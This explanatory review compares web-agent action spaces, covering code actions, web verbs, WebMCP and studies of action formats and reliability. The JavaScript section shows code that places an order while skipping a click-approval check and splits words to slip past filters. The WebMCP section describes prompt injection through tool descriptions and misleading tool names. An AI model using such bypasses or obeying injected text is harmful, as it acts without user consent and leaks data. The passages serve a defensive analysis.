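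This arrangement fits Anthropic's rules for its browser extension. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* prohibits Claude from entering sensitive data itself. Chrome's built-in agent has a similar separation. Parker writes that its model has no direct access to stored passwords and that the agent asks the user before signing in with Google's password manager.

User approval has its own weakness, because the agent supplies the reason for the request. 1Password treats that reason as an untrusted claim and displays it as plain text, but a user in a hurry may still believe it.

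Even a perfect login system protects only the password. Once signed in to a shop as the user, a hijacked agent can change the delivery address and press "Place order" without knowing any secret. 1Password lists what the agent does after signing in among the risks it accepts.

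## Running code and calling a site's own functions

Booking a trip or comparing forty products takes a long series of clicks, many of which an agent can replace with a single code action or call to a site function. In a code action, the model writes a program and the executor runs it. A site function is a program that a developer has written in advance, which the model calls by name with arguments, as in `search_flights("Leeds", "Oslo", "2026-12-18")`.

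### JavaScript in the page

In browser-use, the `evaluate` command runs JavaScript in the page, and Browser Use lists extracting data among its uses. For example, a single call could copy every price from a table of 200 products, whereas a model reading the table might skip a row.

JavaScript in a page has roughly the same powers as the site's own scripts. It can read what the user has typed, change anything on the page and send requests to the site's server, and the browser attaches the user's login cookies to those requests. Here are three programs that could order the kettle without using the agent's `click` command:

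```javascript
// 1
document.querySelector("#place-order").click()

// 2
document.querySelector("form").submit()

// 3
fetch("/orders", {
  method: "POST",
  body: new FormData(document.querySelector("form"))
})
```

Program 1 sends a click event to the button, even if a notice covers it. Program 2 submits the form without using the button and skips the browser's check that the customer has filled in the required fields. Program 3 sends the order directly to the server (assuming the shop accepts orders at `/orders`), so the page might not change.

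If the executor asks the user for approval before any `click` on "Place order", these programs would never trigger the question, because none of them uses that command. Searching the code for forbidden words doesn't help much either, because a program can assemble a word while it runs. In JavaScript, `button["cl" + "ick"]()` does the same thing as `button.click()`.

The browser still enforces the same-origin policy, so a script in the shop's page can't read the user's webmail tab or a card form embedded from a payment company. It also can't open files on the user's computer. But it can often send data from the shop's page to another site, because the policy mainly restricts reading across origins. The agent can also carry information between sites, as it can when it clicks and types.

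Many agents can run JavaScript on a page, but the developer decides whether the model can write the code. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* quotes a reminder from Chrome's developers that an extension with permission to access a site can run custom JavaScript on its pages. Some commercial agents do inject JavaScript.

### Python that drives the browser

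BrowserGym's raw Python option, which its documentation labels "UNSAFE!", runs the agent's code outside the page and lets it control the browser through Playwright. One program can open a shop's website, read a price, switch to another site and type the price there. It can also run JavaScript in any of those pages.

The program can also act outside the browser. Unless the developer confines it to a sandbox, it can do anything the user account running it is allowed to do, such as reading or deleting private files.

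| What the agent might reach | Click and type commands | JavaScript in one page | Python driving the browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements of the current page | Those the agent can name as targets | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| Frames from other origins | Often, by clicking | No | Yes |
| Other tabs | After switching to them | Not if they are from another origin | Yes, within one program |
| Files on the computer | Only through uploads | No | Yes, unless a sandbox prevents it |

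Restricting an agent's clicks is only useful if the agent can't produce the same effect another way. With JavaScript, it can get around restrictions on clicking and typing within the page where the code runs. With unrestricted Python, it can also get around restrictions on tabs and web addresses.

### Scripts that generate training data

A developer can make code safer by limiting the objects it can use. Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, did this in a system that has a language model write short Python scripts against three objects. `dom` finds elements but can't change them. `act` performs mouse and keyboard actions. `expect` checks whether the website's server has received the request that the step should produce. A script that adds the gift message and saves the kettle for later might look like this:

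```python
box = dom.one(css="[name='gift']")
act.click(box)
act.type("Happy birthday, Mum")
act.click(dom.one(text="Save for later"))
expect.backend()
```

The sandbox rejects scripts that import other code or call the browser directly, and `act` rejects targets that are hidden, covered, off-screen or stale. But a script could still press "Place order", because these rules restrict only how it presses buttons.

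The scripts only generate training data, and the finished agent doesn't write Python. The software recorded each script's mouse and keyboard actions along with screenshots, and kept the recording only if the check failed before the script ran and passed afterwards. This produced 3,128 examples, mostly of single skills such as setting a slider or sorting a list, for about four cents each.

Pham-Dinh and colleagues used them to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. The trained agent acts through browser-use's element list, with extra commands for dragging and drawing. The researchers removed the command that runs JavaScript and other commands that bypass the page.

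Training raised the model's success on single-skill tasks from 55.3% to 80.3%, on websites it hadn't seen in training. Whole tasks were a different matter:

| Set-up | Unseen MiniWeb sites | WebArena-Lite | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, untrained | 38.7% | 27.1% | 45.5% | 17.9% |
| Model alone, trained on skills | 39.2% | 20.3% | 32.8% | 8.6% |
| With a planner, untrained | 45.2% | 30.7% | 59.9% | 21.8% |
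| With a planner, trained on whole tasks | 47.8% | 34.2% | 62.1% | 23.2% |
| With a planner, trained on skills | 58.1% | 36.4% | 65.5% | 33.9% |

MiniWeb is the researchers' own set of 65 artificial websites, and the other columns are existing benchmarks. On its own, the trained model often stopped too early because most of its training examples ended after one skill. The skills improved results on whole tasks once the researchers added a planner, an untrained copy of the same model that assigns one step at a time.

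The 10-point advantage over whole-task training on MiniWeb is based on only 62 tasks and is no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence for a similar advantage on Online-Mind2Web, with 280 tasks, is much stronger. These results show that scripts are an efficient source of practice when researchers control the websites, but not that agents do better when they run code during a task. `expect.backend()` depends on that control, because an agent on someone else's shop can't inspect the shop's server.

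### Web verbs

An agent that writes code still has to work out each page for itself. *Position* (Jiang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proposes web verbs, which are ready-made functions for agents to call instead. A web verb has named inputs with fixed types and returns a structured result. It can also have preconditions (what must be true before it runs), postconditions (what must be true after), policy tags and logging hooks, which are points where software records the call.

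In a neutral notation, a verb for the checkout page might look like this:

```
place_order(gift_message: text, max_total: amount) -> order_number
  before:  the user is signed in
           the total is at most max_total
  after:   the shop has issued an order number
  log:     inputs, result and time
```

If the price rises above the limit on the total while the model is computing, `place_order` would refuse the purchase, provided that it checks the total at the moment of purchase. An element index doesn't offer this protection. Because the name `place_order` identifies the action, an executor could also ask the user before every purchase, and the log entry is easier to understand than `click("16")`.

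A developer can implement a verb by calling the site's server through an API (an interface the site provides for other programs) or by writing a script that operates the page. The agent calls the verb the same way in both cases. Jiang, Xi and colleagues want both options because public APIs often cover searching but leave out steps such as choosing a seat. Other steps, such as cancelling a subscription, may depend on the user's current login session.

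Their main example, `get_direction`, operates the Google Maps page. It takes a starting point and a destination, and returns the travel time, distance and route. Inside, a Playwright script does the following:

| Step | How the script finds what it needs |
|---|---|
| Open the directions page | A fixed web address |
| Enter the starting point and press Enter | The first text box with a certain class |
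| Enter the destination and press Enter | The second box with that class |
| Choose driving | `div[aria-label='Driving']` |
| Read the travel time | The class `.Fk3sm` inside the first suggested route |
| Read the distance | The class `.ivN21e` inside the same route |

These selectors are as fragile as any others. The last two look machine-generated, so a new build of Google Maps could break them, and the "Driving" selector would presumably fail if Google Maps were in French. But a maintainer can test the function regularly, and one repair fixes it for every agent that uses it. Without the function, each agent has to find its way through the page on every run.

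The example also shows how a function can hide a failure. The script initially sets the time and distance to "N/A", and if it finds no route, it returns those values without an error. Both fields are text, so the result still has the right type. If the calling program then read "N/A" as zero, it would treat an unreachable hotel as the nearest. A postcondition requiring a positive distance would catch this, but the example doesn't have one.

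### What the prototype shows

Jiang, Xi and colleagues wrote verbs for more than ten websites and tested them on over 100 complex tasks, all of which succeeded. They describe two of the tasks in detail and compare the results with those of a browser-use agent.

In one task, a user who plans to visit museums in Anchorage wants a list of hotels, ranked by total distance to all the museums. With verbs, the model wrote a short program along these lines:

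```
for each hotel:
    total = 0
    for each museum:
        total = total + distance from get_direction(hotel, museum)
sort the hotels by total
```

The model writes one loop that calls `get_direction` for each of the 30 pairs of five hotels and six museums. The browser-use agent instead added the museums as stops on a single route and used that route's length. This was the wrong quantity, although the agent's clicks worked and its answer looked plausible.

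The other task was to furnish a home for at most $1,000 by choosing one item from each of seven categories, with the highest possible total rating. With three candidates per category, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, which a program can check almost instantly. The browser-use agent chose items one at a time until it exceeded the budget, and left some categories empty.

These examples make a good case for doing arithmetic in code. They are weaker evidence for web verbs, because the agent with verbs could also write programs. A browser agent that collected the prices by clicking and then ran the same loop might have found the best furniture too. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to let both agents write code.

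The researchers chose the tasks and wrote the functions, so the perfect score is weak evidence about tasks for which nobody has written a suitable function. Even if the tasks had been a random sample, 100 successes out of 100 would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. The functions were also new when tested, so the result doesn't show how often they break over a year of website updates, which is probably the most important question for a function that depends on `.Fk3sm`.

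### Functions for parts of a page

Developers can also build functions into the standard parts from which they assemble pages, such as date pickers, menus and tables. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CI4A*, did this for 23 types of component in Ant Design, a widely used collection of page parts. Each component gives the agent its current state, a list of functions and the rules for their arguments. To set a date, the agent makes one call:

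```
call("datepicker", "setValue", "2025-12-31")
```

The software checks the arguments before it runs the function, and returns an error if the date has the wrong format or the component is disabled. The state can include information that isn't visible yet. For instance, the agent can see all the cities in a nested menu of provinces and cities without opening each province. On menus of this kind, the agent averaged 1.1 steps with 100% accuracy, compared with 4.2 steps and 74% for the baseline agents.

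Qiu and colleagues tested their agent, Eous, on 182 WebArena tasks. Eous uses component functions where it can, and otherwise clicks and types. The table shows the agents that ran on GPT-5, except an early baseline that completed 26.4% of the tasks.

| Agent | Input | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eous | Screenshot with numbered boxes, plus component data | 86.3% | 4.7 |
| Eous | Accessibility tree, plus component data | 75.3% | 4.2 |
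| AgentOccam | Accessibility tree and screenshot | 70.3% | 10.4 |
| AgentOccam | Accessibility tree | 69.2% | 9.4 |

Eous took fewer than half as many steps with either kind of input. Its success rate was 16 points higher with visual input but only 6 points, or 11 tasks, higher with text input. The functions may not account for all of this lead, because Eous also received the hidden component data and has its own system for planning and reviewing its work.

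The largest limitation is that WebArena's websites don't use these components, so Qiu and colleagues rebuilt the front end with them. The rebuild made the accessibility tree 34% deeper, which may have made the sites harder for AgentOccam. The results show what could happen if websites adopted the interface, but not how Eous would perform on the web as it is.

Component functions are more reusable than functions like `search_flights`, because one date-picker function can work on thousands of sites. But they are less meaningful, because names like `setValue` and `submit` describe how to operate a control, and software can't tell from them whether a call will save an item or buy it.

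### Why fewer steps can help

The usual argument for larger actions is that errors compound. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a task needs every one of its n steps to succeed, the task succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 98% reliability per step:

```
30 steps:  0.98^30 ≈ 0.55
 3 steps:  0.98^3  ≈ 0.94
```

If each click succeeds 98% of the time, replacing 30 clicks with three equally reliable function calls would raise the success rate from about 55% to 94%. A function can improve the success rate even if it is less reliable than a single click. Ten clicks all succeed about 82% of the time, so a function that replaces them helps as long as it works more often than that.

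However, a function like `get_direction` still performs the clicks, so it doesn't really reduce the number of operations that can fail. If each operation failed 2% of the time, a function that performs 30 of them would succeed only 55% of the time. Such a function helps by replacing a model's decisions with tested code, provided that code is more reliable than the model.

Pham-Dinh and colleagues found that ten small open-weight agents succeeded on 62% of single-skill tasks on average. For tasks with n skills, average success was within 3.8 percentage points of the formula's prediction, 0.62ⁿ, at every length. The formula gives 38% for two skills and 24% for three. But an average can follow the formula even if the steps aren't independent, because other differences between short and long tasks may offset the dependence.

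There are good reasons to doubt that steps are independent. Failures often have a common cause, such as a page the model misunderstands or the scaling error that sent all of Han's clicks to the wrong place. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with no errors at all, and the other half have 96% reliability per step. The average is still 98%, but success over 30 steps is now about 65%:

```
(1 + 0.96^30) / 2 ≈ 0.65
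```

Agents can also recover from errors. If an agent corrects half of its failed steps, its effective reliability per step rises to 99%, and it completes 30 steps about 74% of the time. But later steps may be less reliable than early ones, because the model has a longer history to keep track of. The true figure could be above or below 55%, depending on which effect is stronger.

Evidence from real tasks has a similar problem, because long tasks differ from short ones in more than length. Qiu and colleagues found that the baseline agents' success rate fell from 81.1% on tasks of up to five steps to 37.15% on tasks of more than ten, while the visual version of Eous completed 74.3% of the long group. But they grouped the tasks by how many steps a baseline model took. A model that gets stuck takes more steps, so the long group may contain the tasks that were hardest for the baselines, even if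 some could be done in a few steps.

### WebMCP

WebMCP is the most prominent attempt to let agents call a website's own functions. Google Chrome (2026) describes it as a proposed web standard with which a site's developers can offer "tools" to AI agents. It is named after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to outside software, but it is a browser feature and not a version of that protocol.

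A developer registers a tool by giving the browser a name, a description, a schema for the inputs and a function to run. This version for the checkout page follows the format of an example in Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP*, which books a consultation:

```javascript
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "place_order",
  description: "Buy the items in the basket.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
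    properties: {
      gift_message: { type: "string" },
      max_total: { type: "number" }
    },
    required: ["max_total"]
  },
  annotations: { consequentialHint: true },
  execute: async (input) => shop.placeOrder(input)
});
```

`shop.placeOrder` stands for the shop's own code. The agent asks the browser which tools the page offers, then sends the name `place_order` with a message and a maximum total. According to the unofficial guide *WebMCP*, the browser runs the function in the page with the user's existing login. Google Chrome also describes a simpler method for ordinary forms, in which the developer annotates the HTML.

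The `consequentialHint` in the example marks an action as important or hard to reverse, so that the browser or agent can ask the user first. Google Chrome's (2026) advice to websites lists two other labels: `readOnlyHint` for tools that change nothing, and `untrustedContentHint` for tools whose results may contain text from strangers, such as customer reviews.

Other websites can't use a page's tools by default, but a site can share them with origins it chooses. Google warns that even a read-only tool can reveal personal information, such as a list of favourite products. An embedded frame from another origin, such as a payment company's card form on a shop's page, can't register tools unless the surrounding page permits it.

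WebMCP is still experimental. An April 2026 copy of its specification, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, states that it is a draft, neither a W3C standard nor on the path to becoming one. Nabors (2026), in *Google and OpenAI Want Your Site to Talk to Agents*, reported that this was still true in September. By then, WebMCP was available in ChatGPT's built-in browser and in a Chrome origin trial, which lets sites that sign up use a feature before its general release. The trial runs from Chrome 149 to 156. Microsoft has also run an origin trial in Edge, and the registration page, Microsoft's *WebMCP*, lists an expiry date of 17 November 2026.

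*WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting WebMCP into live products. Google promised support in Gemini in Chrome, its browser's built-in assistant, in *15 updates from Google I/O 2026* (Google Chrome, 2026). But Apple's Safari team opposes the proposal, and Firefox had no stated position when Web Platform DX's *document.modelContext* listed the browsers' views. According to that page, it is very unlikely that all major browsers will support WebMCP in its current form.

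Google Chrome's page says that WebMCP can significantly improve agents' reliability but gives no measurements. According to *Intent to Experiment*, the Chrome trial announcement, the developers plan to collect data on how often agents use tools and how long the calls take.

### Will enough sites offer functions?

The web has so many sites that most tasks won't match a ready-made function. Jiang, Xi and colleagues accept this, but argue that unusual requests often break down into common operations such as searching, filtering and paying. An agent can call functions for those operations and click through the rest. Another obstacle, according to Google Chrome, is that an agent has to visit a site to find out whether it offers any tools.

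An agent that can fall back on clicks can use sites that offer no functions, but it is harder to control. If a shop offers `place_order` but the agent can still order with `click("16")`, a rule that applies only to `place_order` won't prevent a purchase. Removing clicks would fix this, but the agent would then be useless on sites without functions.

How much each function does also matters. Jiang, Xi and colleagues point out that a shop could offer searching, adding to the basket and paying as separate functions, or combine them into one. With a single function, the agent might not be able to compare products before buying. But if the functions are very small, the agent again needs many steps.

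Sites also have to maintain these functions. A shop that redesigns its checkout has to update the function as well as the page, and the two could stop matching. Jiang, Xi and colleagues suggest a new HTML attribute, `stable-public-locator`, for elements that a site promises not to rename. They also suggest tools that record a series of clicks and turn it into a function. Qiu and colleagues found adapting Ant Design by hand labour-intensive and hope that language models can take over the work.

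Nabors lists several changes to the WebMCP interface during 2026, including the removal of two functions in March and a move of the whole interface from the browser's `navigator` object to `document`. A site that adopted WebMCP early would have had to rewrite its code.

Website owners may not want to write these functions, because many shops earn money from advertisements and suggested extras, which an agent that calls one function could skip. Jiang, Xi and colleagues reply that a function can prepare a purchase and leave the last step to the user, so the shop can still show its offers and ask for consent. They also expect outside developers to write functions for popular sites before the owners do, much as people write browser extensions. This would speed up adoption, but users would have to place a lot of trust in a stranger's function that runs in their logged-in session.

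A site's owner can write its functions to serve the owner's own interests. A shop's `search_products` could list the most profitable kettles first and leave out the cheapest. The shop could do the same on its pages, but an agent that reads only the function's output is less likely to notice.

The Safari team has a more basic objection, which Grigsby (2026) quotes and agrees with in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*. The team argues that if agents struggle with a page, its developers should improve the HTML and accessibility labels, which would also help disabled users. This is a strong argument for simple controls, since a properly labelled button helps everyone. It's weaker for a task such as booking a trip to several cities, where the agent would still have to take many steps even with good labels. Another reason for caution appears in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026),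 a record of a review by the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, where one reviewer noted that people have already started to put text for agents into accessibility labels, which are meant for human users.

### Descriptions that mislead the agent

An agent chooses a function by its name and description, but either can be misleading. A dishonest shop could register a tool called `save_for_later` that places the order. hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes the Safari team's observation that, according to WebMCP's own specification, there is "no guarantee" that a tool does what it declares. Even an honest developer can choose an ambiguous name, such as `complete_basket`, which might mean checking the basket or paying for it.

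The description can also carry a prompt injection. In *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, Huang (2025) gives the example of a weather tool whose name includes an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and reveal the user's location. Google Chrome (2026), in its guidance for agent developers, calls this a malicious manifest. It also warns of contaminated outputs, in which an honest site's tool returns hostile text that someone else wrote, such as a comment. This guidance shows that prompt injection works through tools too, although Google Chrome Labs' demonstration page advertises WebMCP as more secure than reading the page.

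Arguments to a function can leak data as well. A malicious weather tool might list the user's date of birth as a required input, and an agent that knows the date might supply it. Google suggests having a second model check that each call matches the user's request and contains only the necessary personal data.

WebMCP's supporters reply that agents already face all these risks. At a meeting with the W3C reviewers in August 2026, Dominic Farolino of Google argued that an agent can type private information into the wrong form on any website, and that no feature inside a web page can prevent this. A dishonest shop can also put the label "Save for later" on an ordinary button that buys the kettle. Matthew Atkinson, one of the reviewers, answered that a feature built into the web should improve the current situation, and that standardizing WebMCP with these problems unsolved would make it worse.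 At earlier meetings, the reviewers had also complained that the proposal covers authorization in too little detail, including what happens when an agent reaches a login prompt.

Farolino is probably right that the protection has to come from the agent or the browser. But the labels in WebMCP aren't enough for this, because the site writes them. Google advises agents to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or labels clearly indicate otherwise. This protects users if a developer forgets to add a label, but not if a shop marks `place_order` as read-only.

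The command-line program agent-browser treats everything a page supplies about its tools, including their names, labels and results, as untrusted. It also tells agents not to accept a page's claim that the user has consented. According to its documentation, marking text as untrusted doesn't stop prompt injection. Users can turn off page tools with `--no-webmcp`.

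## How the choice of actions affects reliability

Code and site functions give an agent more ways to finish a task, but the model can misuse any action it has. Reliability also depends on the format in which the model has to write an action, even if the set of actions stays the same.

### Writing out an action or picking it from a list

The most direct comparison comes from Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, published in March. They ran GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, on the 104 test tasks of Mind2Web-Live, which take place on live websites. The model read each page as text and gave its actions in one of three formats:

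| Format | Available actions | What the model wrote | Invalid actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action object | Click, type, select, hover | The action and its target, in full | 34.0% |
| Action ID | Click, type, select, hover | The identifier of one entry in a list of valid actions | 2.0% |
| Expanded | Broader commands such as `google_search`, `goto`, `fill_form` and `get_final_answer`, along with clicks | The command, its input and an element number | 3.0% |

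An invalid action is one whose target doesn't exist on the page. The top two rows have the same four actions, so the fall from 34.0% to 2.0% comes from the format.

A valid action can still be the wrong one. Suppose the user wants to pay with a gift card, but the checkout form has no place to enter one. A model that writes out its actions might try to click an "Apply gift card" button. The executor finds no such button and returns an error, and no harm is done. A model that has to choose 14, 15 or 16 from a list can't make that mistake, but it might choose 16 and place the order, which would not return an error. Aghzal and colleagues report that the model tended to choose arbitrarily from the list when it was unsure.

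The expanded set also caused other problems. When the model got stuck, it often turned to a web search or a direct link. Of its `goto` commands, 32.0% led to pages that didn't exist, and 16.7% of all its actions took place outside the intended site. In one case it looked for sports information on Wikipedia instead of ESPN. Leaving the site may be harmless if the user only wants a fact, but another task, finding the nearest GameStop and setting it as the home store, can be done only on GameStop's site. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar problems, with 25.3% and 31.2% of their direct links leading to pages that didn't exist.

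Many valid actions also had no effect. Of GPT-5 nano's actions, 34.2% left the page unchanged. On the Six Flags site, the agent tried three times to select "Great Escape Park" from a menu, reopening the menu between attempts, and failed every time.

The comparison of formats covers invalid actions rather than completed tasks, so it doesn't show which format gets more work done. Other results from the same study suggest that validity isn't the main obstacle. With the expanded set and a correct plan written by people, the agent still completed only 36.4% of the tasks. (A language model judged success, and it agreed with a manual check in 43 of 50 cases.)

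### Why a list doesn't always prevent invented actions

A result from November 2026 seems to contradict the 2.0% figure. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older open-weight model, a list of the available actions at every step, with an instruction in capital letters not to output anything else. Yet 32.6% of its 2,071 actions weren't on the list.

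The most important difference is probably in the reply. The model in the November study had to copy out a whole entry from the list, including the selector, and could change only the typed value and a short explanation. For the "Place order" button, the two kinds of reply would look roughly like this:

```
Copying the entry:
{"ACTION": "CLICK", "SELECTOR": "//form/div[3]/button[2]", "TEXT": "Place order"}

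Giving the identifier:
16
```

Both models can see what is on the page, but a model that copies its target from a list writes it piece by piece and can depart from the list at any point. The March paper's appendix prints a very similar copying prompt, so the paper's 34.0% error rate may also come from a model that had a list and failed to copy from it. That would explain why two such different models had nearly the same error rate. The studies also used different websites and defined errors slightly differently, so the reply format may not explain the whole gap.

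Some of the 32.6% could be slips in copying a long selector, which would count as invented even if the model had chosen the right button. But in the most common pattern, the model tried to use elements called "Search", "Explore" or "Find" that the page didn't have. For example, when looking for a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax, it tried to type into a box called "Search make, model, or keyword". The list contained no such box, and clicking the "Shop" link would have been a valid next step. The model seems to have named an element that a car website would normally have.

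Aghzal and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these numbers whether the next action would be invented. Before the model had written anything, the probe reached an AUC of 0.80, meaning it correctly ranks a random invented action against a random valid one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also translated the later layers' activations into words and found that these layers had converged on general labels such as "Search" and "Enter" in the invented cases and on text from the page in the valid ones.

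This suggests that the model often chooses a general strategy first and then writes a target to match, whether or not that target is on the page. It would also explain why a stern instruction in the prompt doesn't solve the problem.

But this explanation is incomplete. Shifting the activations in the direction found by a probe corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. When the list was in numbered Markdown instead of JSON, the same shift corrected only 58%, so the direction partly reflects the layout of the prompt. In cases where the model had invented a "Search" target, scrambling the list lowered the probability of that word to 0.325, whereas scrambling the task description left it at 0.672. Something in the list was therefore encouraging the invention, but the researchers couldn't identify what.

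When the valid action that the model had chosen was deleted from the list and the step was run again, the model invented an action in 38% of cases. In the rest, it presumably chose another action from the list, though not necessarily a sensible one.

### Removing actions: AgentOccam

The best-known argument for a small action space is Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AGENTOCCAM*. They took the standard agent from the WebArena benchmark, which had 12 commands, and kept only `click`, `type` and `go_back`. They then added five commands of their own:

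- `note` records something for later.
- `stop` ends the task with an answer.
- `go_home` returns to a page that lists the available sites, and works only in tasks that involve several sites.
- `branch` adds a sub-plan.
- `prune` abandons a sub-plan and returns to an earlier one.

AgentOccam changed the set of actions, rewrote the page descriptions and changed which parts of earlier pages the model could see. With GPT-4 Turbo, the success rate on WebArena's 812 tasks rose from 16.5% to 43.1%.

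It would be easy to credit all 26.6 points to the shorter list of actions. Yang and colleagues also added their changes one at a time on a subset of 190 tasks, and the results show how much came from each stage:

| Version (each row adds to the one above) | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Eight commands removed; `note`, `stop` and `go_home` added | 25.8% | 23.2% |
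| Scrolling removed; the model receives the whole page | 30.0% | 24.2% |
| Page descriptions condensed | 34.7% | 30.0% |
| Selected parts of earlier pages added | 36.8% | 32.1% |
| `branch` and `prune` added; history limited to the current plan | 44.2% | 33.7% |

Both models gained 11.6 points with the first round of removals, though this includes any benefit from the three new commands. For GPT-4 Turbo, the gain was a little over a third of the total 30-point improvement.

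The action counts from the full benchmark make the cause less clear. The original agent had never used four of the eight removed commands (`noop`, `go_forward`, `tab_focus` and `tab_close`). The other four made up about 16% of its actions, and most of those were `goto`. After the change, the agent averaged 13.3 steps per task instead of 6.2, and its clicks rose from 2,328 to 7,119. Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to fewer distractions. But an agent that takes twice as many steps would probably complete more tasks anyway, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

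The last row is also puzzling because GPT-4 Turbo completed 14 more of the 190 tasks with the planning commands `branch` and `prune` than without them, yet used them only 15 times in total. It also went back to earlier pages about five times as often, which may have helped. Gemini used the planning commands 102 times and completed only three more tasks. Each version ran once, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

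Removing scrolling stopped the model from scrolling up and down aimlessly, but it roughly doubled the average page description on the full benchmark, from 1,652 to 3,376 tokens per step. The longer descriptions were manageable on WebArena's sites but wouldn't be on the largest web pages.

These results are from 2024, when models were much weaker than current ones. AgentOccam scored much higher with GPT-5 in Qiu and colleagues' tests, but those tests don't isolate the effect of the shorter action list. There is also weak evidence in favor of a longer list, since browser-use did best in Guan and colleagues' component tests when it had more tools and a larger allowance of actions. Newer models may be better at avoiding unhelpful actions.

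### One action for a whole form

A designer can also shorten a task by merging actions. *LoWAgent* has only four commands: `goto`, `click` for a numbered link, `fill` for a numbered form, and `stop`. `goto` accepts only paths on the current site, so the agent can't use it to open another site, such as Wikipedia.

The `fill` command takes any number of fields and then submits the form. An agent can use it to enter eight passenger details and submit them in one step. Separate commands would take nine, and each step would give the model another opportunity for error. Fields left out of the command keep their current values, so the agent doesn't have to re-enter an address that the site has already filled in. But if a shop has ticked a box for a monthly subscription, the agent has to notice the box and clear it in the same command.

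The merged action also works only if the model can see every field in advance. If a form loads a list of regions after the agent chooses a country, the agent can't choose a region in the first command, and that command submits the form before the list can appear. *LoWAgent* uses websites that its own researchers wrote, and its agent reads the HTML without displaying the page, so the action space suits these sites unusually well.

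*LoWAgent* reports that strong models completed most of the English text tasks with only four commands: 86.4% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 83.6% for GPT-6 Luna. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, completed 12.7% with the same commands. The benchmark doesn't compare the merged `fill` with field-by-field typing, so we can't tell from the scores how much the merging helped.

Agents also made bad choices when the list of actions was short. In a second test, the sites displayed a cookie notice and then an advertisement for an app. The agent could dismiss both with an ordinary `click`, but following the "Install the app" link ended the task in failure. The success rate of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the best model on the sites without these interruptions, fell below 20% in every language.

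### Checks and retries

Software can reject some bad actions before they reach the page. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, describe an agent with eight tools:

| Tool | Effect |
|---|---|
| `click`, `hover` | Act on a numbered element |
| `type_text` | Enters text without submitting it |
| `search` | Enters text and submits it |
| `select_dropdown_option` | Picks an option from a menu |
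| `scroll`, `go_back` | Move around the page or the browsing history |
| `exit` | Ends the task with an answer or a status message |

Separate tools for typing and searching are a simple way to avoid accidental submission, because the model has to choose whether to submit. The action set has no `goto`, so the agent can't navigate directly to a web address it made up.

Before each action runs, the software checks that:

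1. the model has called exactly one tool
2. the arguments have the right form
3. the element number exists on the current page
4. the model has given its reasoning
5. the agent isn't repeating an action that had no effect

If a check fails, the model receives an error message and can try again up to five times.

Retries look very powerful on paper. If 34% of attempts were invalid and every attempt were independent, all six would fail only 0.15% of the time:

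```
0.34^6 ≈ 0.0015
```

But the attempts aren't independent, because the model is given the same page and may try to use the same missing search box again. The error message could lead it to change its plan or merely to pick an element that exists, and the software records a valid action in both cases. Only the check for repetition tests whether actions achieve anything, and it would have been useful on the Six Flags menu. The checks plausibly help, but Lee and colleagues don't measure how much.

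### Disagreement as a warning sign

None of those checks can tell whether the model is unsure. Lee and colleagues get a rough measure by asking the model for several candidate actions at the same step and counting the votes. The margin is the share of votes for the most popular action minus the share for the runner-up. With ten candidates on the checkout form, it might look like this:

```
9 for click 16, 1 for click 15:                   0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8
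4 for click 16, 3 for click 15, 3 for filling 14: 0.4 - 0.3 = 0.1
```

Failed tasks tended to have smaller margins than successful ones. The researchers therefore used the majority vote when the candidates agreed, and called the model again to choose when they didn't. With five candidates per step, this raised success on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite to 47.9%, compared with 42.4% for majority voting alone and 38.8% for a single candidate. The 47.9% is for the best of several thresholds, and the average across them was 45.6%.

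Using the extra call at every step was less effective because the call sometimes overrode a clear majority. Runs where this never happened succeeded 46.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for runs where it happened at least once.

Majority voting is easier with some arguments than others. Two votes for `click 16` clearly match, but "N/A" and "Not found" are different strings with the same meaning, so Lee and colleagues used another model to group such answers. Even so, the score on the longer Online-Mind2Web tasks fell from 22.6% with one candidate to 15.1% with 20. They think differently worded versions of the same action probably split the vote.

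Agreement among the candidates also doesn't prove that an action is correct. They all come from the same model, so if it has learned to associate car websites with search boxes, all ten candidates may try to use one on a page that doesn't have it.

### Stopping, asking and reporting that a task is impossible

An agent that can only click and type has to act on the page at every step, even if it doesn't know what to do. Aghzal and colleagues argue in the March paper that an action space should let the model signal uncertainty, for example by asking for clarification or a new plan. They didn't test such an action, but they found that one round of replanning after a failure improved results, which suggests that recognizing a dead end is useful if the agent can act on it.

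The simplest version adds "none of these" to a numbered list, which would let the model report that the gift-card field is missing instead of inventing a button or pressing a real one. In NorthCUA's tests of a similar option, the largest model correctly reported about three quarters of missing targets.

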